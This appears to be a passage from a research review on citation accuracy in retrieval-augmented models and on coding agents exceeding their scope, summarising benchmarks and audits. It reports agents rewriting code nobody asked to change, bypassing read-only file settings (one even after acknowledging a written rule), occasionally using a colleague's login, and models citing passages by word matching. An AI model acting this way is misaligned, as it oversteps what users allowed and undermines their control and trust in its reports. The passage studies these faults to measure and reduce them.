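In their main test, the researchers took four words from a sentence in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer and added them to a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the input. Citations moved to the altered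 passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% of cases on a set based on web pages.

In another version, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. Across four models, only 0.2% of citations moved to the new passage. When the new passage also contained four words from the answer, 2% to 12% of citations moved to it. The models therefore rarely cited irrelevant passages unless those passages shared wording with the answer.

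The result shows that shared wording can change a citation, but it doesn't show that the model originally answered from memory. The model may have used the right passage to write the sentence and then picked the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also note that a model may cite the altered passage because it now contains words from the answer, which could be a way of following the instruction to use the passages.

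Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer. In ALCE's tests on one set of questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% when it wrote its answer from five supplied passages. Citation recall was 26.7% when it answered without passages and a search tool then found one to match each statement.

Few studies vary both irrelevant text and citation rules. Khan and Bhuyan changed the passages, and Zheng and colleagues added irrelevant papers, but neither study varied its citation rule. A direct test would use the same questions and supporting passages, with and without distractors, under several citation rules, and score the four demands separately. It would show, for example, whether distractors do more harm when a rule requires exactly one citation per sentence.

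### Training and quotations

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't necessarily improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had built by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents' citations moved to the altered passages about as often as the original model's did, and slightly more often for one agent on one set of questions. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more.

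Rewarding a model for its choice of source can help more. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to search for the paper an author had cited in a given passage. Its accuracy on papers from a later year rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. However, the reward required matching the author's choice, so the model got no credit for finding a different paper that supported the passage equally well.

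Asking for an exact quotation with each citation would make some errors easier to catch. Most of Verma's wrong-page examples already included quotations. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a simple text search could have flagged the error. In the meeting-notes example, a program could search paragraph 25 for the quoted decision about laptops, fail to find it, and locate it in paragraph 52. Someone would still have to check that the quotation supports the bullet.

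## Scope rules in coding and file work

A scope rule limits what an agent may change when it edits files or runs commands. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the travel figure in paragraph 14 of the meeting notes. The agent corrects it, but also rewords paragraph 15 and saves a second copy of the file. These extra changes resemble over-inclusion in a written answer, but they are easier to miss because the user may look only at paragraph 14.

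### What a request allows

A limit can cover part of a file, whole files, or the system, including its installed software and settings. Users rarely state the limit explicitly. "Fix this function" implies that the agent should leave other functions alone, but it leaves unclear whether the agent may restructure this one. A user who asks "Why is this slow?" is requesting an explanation, and an agent that responds by editing the code has assumed that the user also wants a fix.

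Many experiments on agents therefore measure unrequested changes rather than breaches of an explicit rule. Stating a limit may solve the problem if the user hasn't set one, but a different fix is needed when the agent breaks a rule it was already given.

### Why tests miss unwanted changes

Programmers check code with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. The tests show whether the code works in the cases they cover, but not whether the agent changed more than it needed to.

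Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured this in *When Models Edit Too Much* using 400 short Python functions. They put one or two small errors into each function and asked models to fix it. Because they had introduced the errors themselves, they knew the smallest possible repair, which never touched more than two lines. In one case a one-line change was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to handle unusual inputs. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's version both passed all five tests.

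The researchers measured the unnecessary part of each working repair:

excess = d(model's version, faulty version) − d(correct version, faulty version)

Here d is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and needs one replaced, a model that replaces 30 has an excess of 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. The average excess across 50 model settings was 0.195. A large excess doesn't always mean a bad repair, but a person who reviewed 100 of the largest rewrites found unnecessary edits in 82% of the clear cases.

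Tests can also miss breaches of a project's written rules. In *CONTEXTCOV*, Sharma (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.2 try to fix 300 bugs from 12 Python projects. Of its solutions, 159 passed the tests, but 49 of those failed automatic checks of the projects' rules.

### Comparing files before and after

SWE-Misbehavior, an October 2026 benchmark from Do and colleagues, tests directly for unrequested changes. Its 7,400 tasks come from 115 public projects and fall into three groups: writing a missing function, deleting or moving files and functions, and running or testing a function. The prompts average only 19 tokens, so the limits are mostly implied by the task rather than stated.

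Programs compare the functions and files before and after each run. A model judge reads the log to decide whether the agent changed the system unnecessarily, for example by installing packages. The researchers tested three open agent frameworks (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper emphasises the highest rates among these ten combinations. The medians give a better idea of typical behaviour:

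| Unrequested change | Task | Highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function body altered | Writing code | 59.3% | 21.1% |
| Function body altered | Managing files | 38.0% | 23.3% |
| Existing files modified | Writing code | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Existing files modified | Managing files | 21.5% | 3.5% |
| Existing files modified | Running or testing | 30.0% | 5.3% |
| New files left behind | Running or testing | 79.0% | 17.8% |
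| System changed | Running or testing | 53.0% | 4.3% |

In the code-writing tasks, the agent had to supply the missing code, so the check compared only the docstring, the written description at the top of the function. GPT-5 in OpenHands often rewrote that description, so its 59.3% figure doesn't mean that it damaged working code that often. In the file-management tasks, the check covered the whole function, which the agent was supposed to move unchanged.

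The 79% figure comes from Claude Code, which often left behind a script after running or testing a function. The benchmark allows temporary files if the agent removes them, so leaving one behind is a milder fault than changing existing files.

The figures for system changes are less certain. The judge agreed with people on 92.5% of 200 runs, but violations were so rare in that sample that the agreement was no better than chance (a kappa of −0.01).

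The rate of unnecessary changes depends on the framework as well as the model. When running or testing functions, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the system unnecessarily in 53% of runs with OpenHands but 11% with smolagents, although it failed about half of the tasks with both.

### When a question leads to an edit

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether agents make changes when a user only asks questions. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions from a public collection and cut each one partway through. The model under test then continued the session for up to three exchanges, while a second model played the user and simulated the output of the agent's commands. A judge read the whole session but scored only the new part.

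A test that continues a real session is harder to recognise as a test. When a model was asked to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, it chose continued sessions over other real sessions 42% of the time, about as often as it chose the original sessions (43%).

Lim and Neo used three scenarios with three models, for 900 audits. In one scenario, every new message from the user was a "how" or "why" question. In another, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. In the third, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's login details were nearby. The table shows how many of 100 audits contained the unwanted action:

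| Model | Changed files when asked a question | Bypassed the read-only setting | Bypassed it despite a written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31 | 87–94 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 87–94 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 94 | 0 |

The models used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 audits. The average overeagerness score was also low, between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score.

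In one audit, the user asked why the agent had chosen its approach to handling errors and whether that approach would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files. Some users would welcome those edits. An agent had also written all of the code in the original sessions, so a model might reasonably expect the user to want it to make the changes.

The rates for questions also depend on what counts as a change. A person checked ten of these audits and disagreed with the judge on three, in which the agent had edited only comments or documentation. When the ten are weighted to represent all 300 audits, the person's judgments imply that about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts involved a material change. Ten audits are too few for a precise estimate, but the rate of changes to the program itself is probably well below the figures in the table.

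The read-only scenario shows how much an explicit rule can help. Without one, an agent might mistake the read-only setting for a fault and fix it. When the project's instruction file prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions, two of the models stopped doing either. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 audits, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule before looking for a way around it.

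### Following a project's written rules

Many software projects keep such rules in an instruction file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. The instructions averaged 1,717 tokens and about 12 constraints each. The best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly, and performance fell as instructions got longer.

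*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on realistic coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. The AGENTIF result sounds worse, but it measures how often a model met every constraint in a task. A model that met each of 12 constraints 90% of the time, with independent failures, would meet all of them in only 28% of tasks. The two results therefore don't show whether models have improved.

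Some of this compliance is coincidence, because a model may do what a rule requires even without the rule. To estimate how often this happens, Huang and colleagues ran tasks with the rule removed. They used the results and their own judgement to label rules that oppose the models' usual behaviour. Every model scored lower on those rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The scores are uncertain, since a model judge took part in 87% of the verdicts and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample.

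Agents also break project rules in ordinary use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in 268 public projects. Average compliance was 59.8% across 2,053 rules that programs could check. Agents followed most of these rules either every time or never. Part of that split may come from small samples, because a rule that applied only once can score only 0% or 100%.

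### When the instruction file is out of date

A rule may also become outdated as the code changes. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (October 2026) built 40 small Python projects with this problem. For example, the instruction file told the agent to report messages with the `print` command, while all the existing code used a logging tool. The agents had to add a feature, which required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. The request didn't mention conventions.

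Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each did every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence, an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if the documentation and the code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
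|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the instruction file | 90.1% | not reported |
| Choices matching the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

The sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code by 87.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 83.6 to 90.9.

The rewrites are the clearest breach of scope, because the user had asked only for a new feature. In those 20 runs, Codex CLI removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The project's original tests failed in 17 of the runs but passed in the other three, so tests catch only some unrequested changes.

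Following the file is harder to call an error, because the file contained an explicit rule and nothing in the request told the agent to disregard it. A team might write a new convention into the file before updating the old code. The added sentence would then make agents keep using the old convention. Xu and Wu didn't test that case.

They attribute the behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, because the file reaches the model as an instruction while the code arrives as lower-ranked tool output. The sentence's success fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't change how the file reached the model. Supplying the same file as tool output would test the explanation more directly.

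### Separating the causes

An agent might exceed its scope because it hasn't read the relevant code, because it overlooks a rule among other project text, or because it tends to do more than the user asked. The experiments can partly distinguish these causes.

Models often read files poorly, but this doesn't seem to explain most of their unwanted changes. In SWE-Misbehavior, failing to read the right files was the most frequent fault in every group of tasks, although that measure also counts reading too many. When Do and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of written rules in smolagents, reading faults fell from 52% to 39% of runs, while unwanted changes to function bodies stayed at about 12%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the outdated file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86% of its choices in those runs still matched the file.

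There is little evidence that models overlook rules in instruction files of ordinary length. In McMillan's experiment with the "// @tracked" comment, there was no detectable effect from the file's length, the rule's position in a 250-line file, or a contradictory instruction in a second file. For length and the contradictory instruction, the data were 10 to 20 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The evidence that position has no effect is weaker. The rule was very simple, so the results may not apply to rules that require judgement. AGENTIF found lower performance with longer instructions, but longer instructions may contain more or harder rules.

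Zhu and colleagues' experiment best isolates the tendency to do too much. The functions averaged about ten lines, there were no other files to read, and no rule could get lost, yet the models still rewrote far more than they needed to. Asking them to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 points. Misjudging what the user wanted was therefore part of the problem, but about two-thirds of the excess remained.

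Agents also leave out required changes, and their tendency to add unwanted ones doesn't account for most broken project rules. In Huang and colleagues' test, models broke rules that required an action 23.8% of the time and rules that prohibited or limited something 20.8% of the time.

### Narrower tools and smaller edits

General warnings helped less than the specific rule about read-only files. Do and colleagues wrote 12 rules for agents, including one to limit all changes to what the task requires. They also built five tools with narrow functions, such as replacing the code of one named function. In the full version of their method, another model chose which rules and tools each task needed. The table shows rates of unwanted changes for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

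| Method | Function bodies, smolagents | Other files, smolagents | Function bodies, OpenHands | Other files, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 11.9% | 5.3% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| Written rules | 11.7% | 4.8% | 18.6% | 10.7% |
| Selected rules and tools | 0.3% | 1.7% | 10.7% | 10.1% |

The tools greatly reduced changes to function bodies in smolagents, partly because the replacement tool automatically preserves the docstring. In OpenHands, agents could still use the ordinary editor and command line, and the written rules alone protected other files almost as well as the full method.

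Restricting which files an agent may change is simpler, but permission to edit a file covers everything in it. For this reason, unwanted changes to function bodies fell only from 16.9% to 13.4% when Do and colleagues enforced file permissions in OpenHands.

Training can also make edits smaller. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to repair code by reinforcement learning. A repair that passed the tests received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and one that failed received −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a broken one. On types of error absent from the training data, the average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 when the reward depended only on correctness. The success rate was higher, at 78.2% compared with 73.5%.

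### Turning project rules into checks

ContextCov, which Sharma published in March 2026, turns a project's written rules into programs that check the agent's work. A model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule that applies only to backend tests. Another model then writes the check.

The form of the check depends on the rule. If a rule forbids a command, a small program intercepts the command before it runs. If a rule concerns style, the check searches the structure of the code for the forbidden pattern. If a rule limits how parts of the project may depend on each other, the check maps which files use which. Rules that require judgement go to a model judge, which can only issue warnings. The agent receives a message identifying the broken rule and can try again for up to five rounds.

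Sharma compared this with two alternatives on the 300 bugs:

| Feedback to the agent | Passed every rule check | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| None, rules in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The agent fixed slightly more bugs with the checks than without them. The compliance figures are weaker evidence, because the same checks supplied both the feedback and the final score. A separate model critic found no violations in 30.1% of solutions made with the checks and 29.2% of those made without feedback, so by its standard compliance barely improved. The 50.3% figure is also doubtful, because the paper gives identical results, 151 clean solutions out of 300, for the executable checks and for the model critic, so one set may be a copying error.

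People examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and found that about 83% were real. Some false alarms result from Sharma's choice to interpret unclear rules strictly. For example, the check for "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. Developers can inspect and edit each check before using it.

Not every rule can become a check. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* found that programs could measure compliance with only 62.9% of the explicit rules it collected. Enforcement also makes outdated rules more harmful, because the agent can no longer follow the code instead. Sharma argues, however, that a blocked action at least prompts someone to correct the file.

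Some scope rules are simple to check. For the meeting notes, a program could compare the file before and after the edit and reject any change outside paragraph 14.
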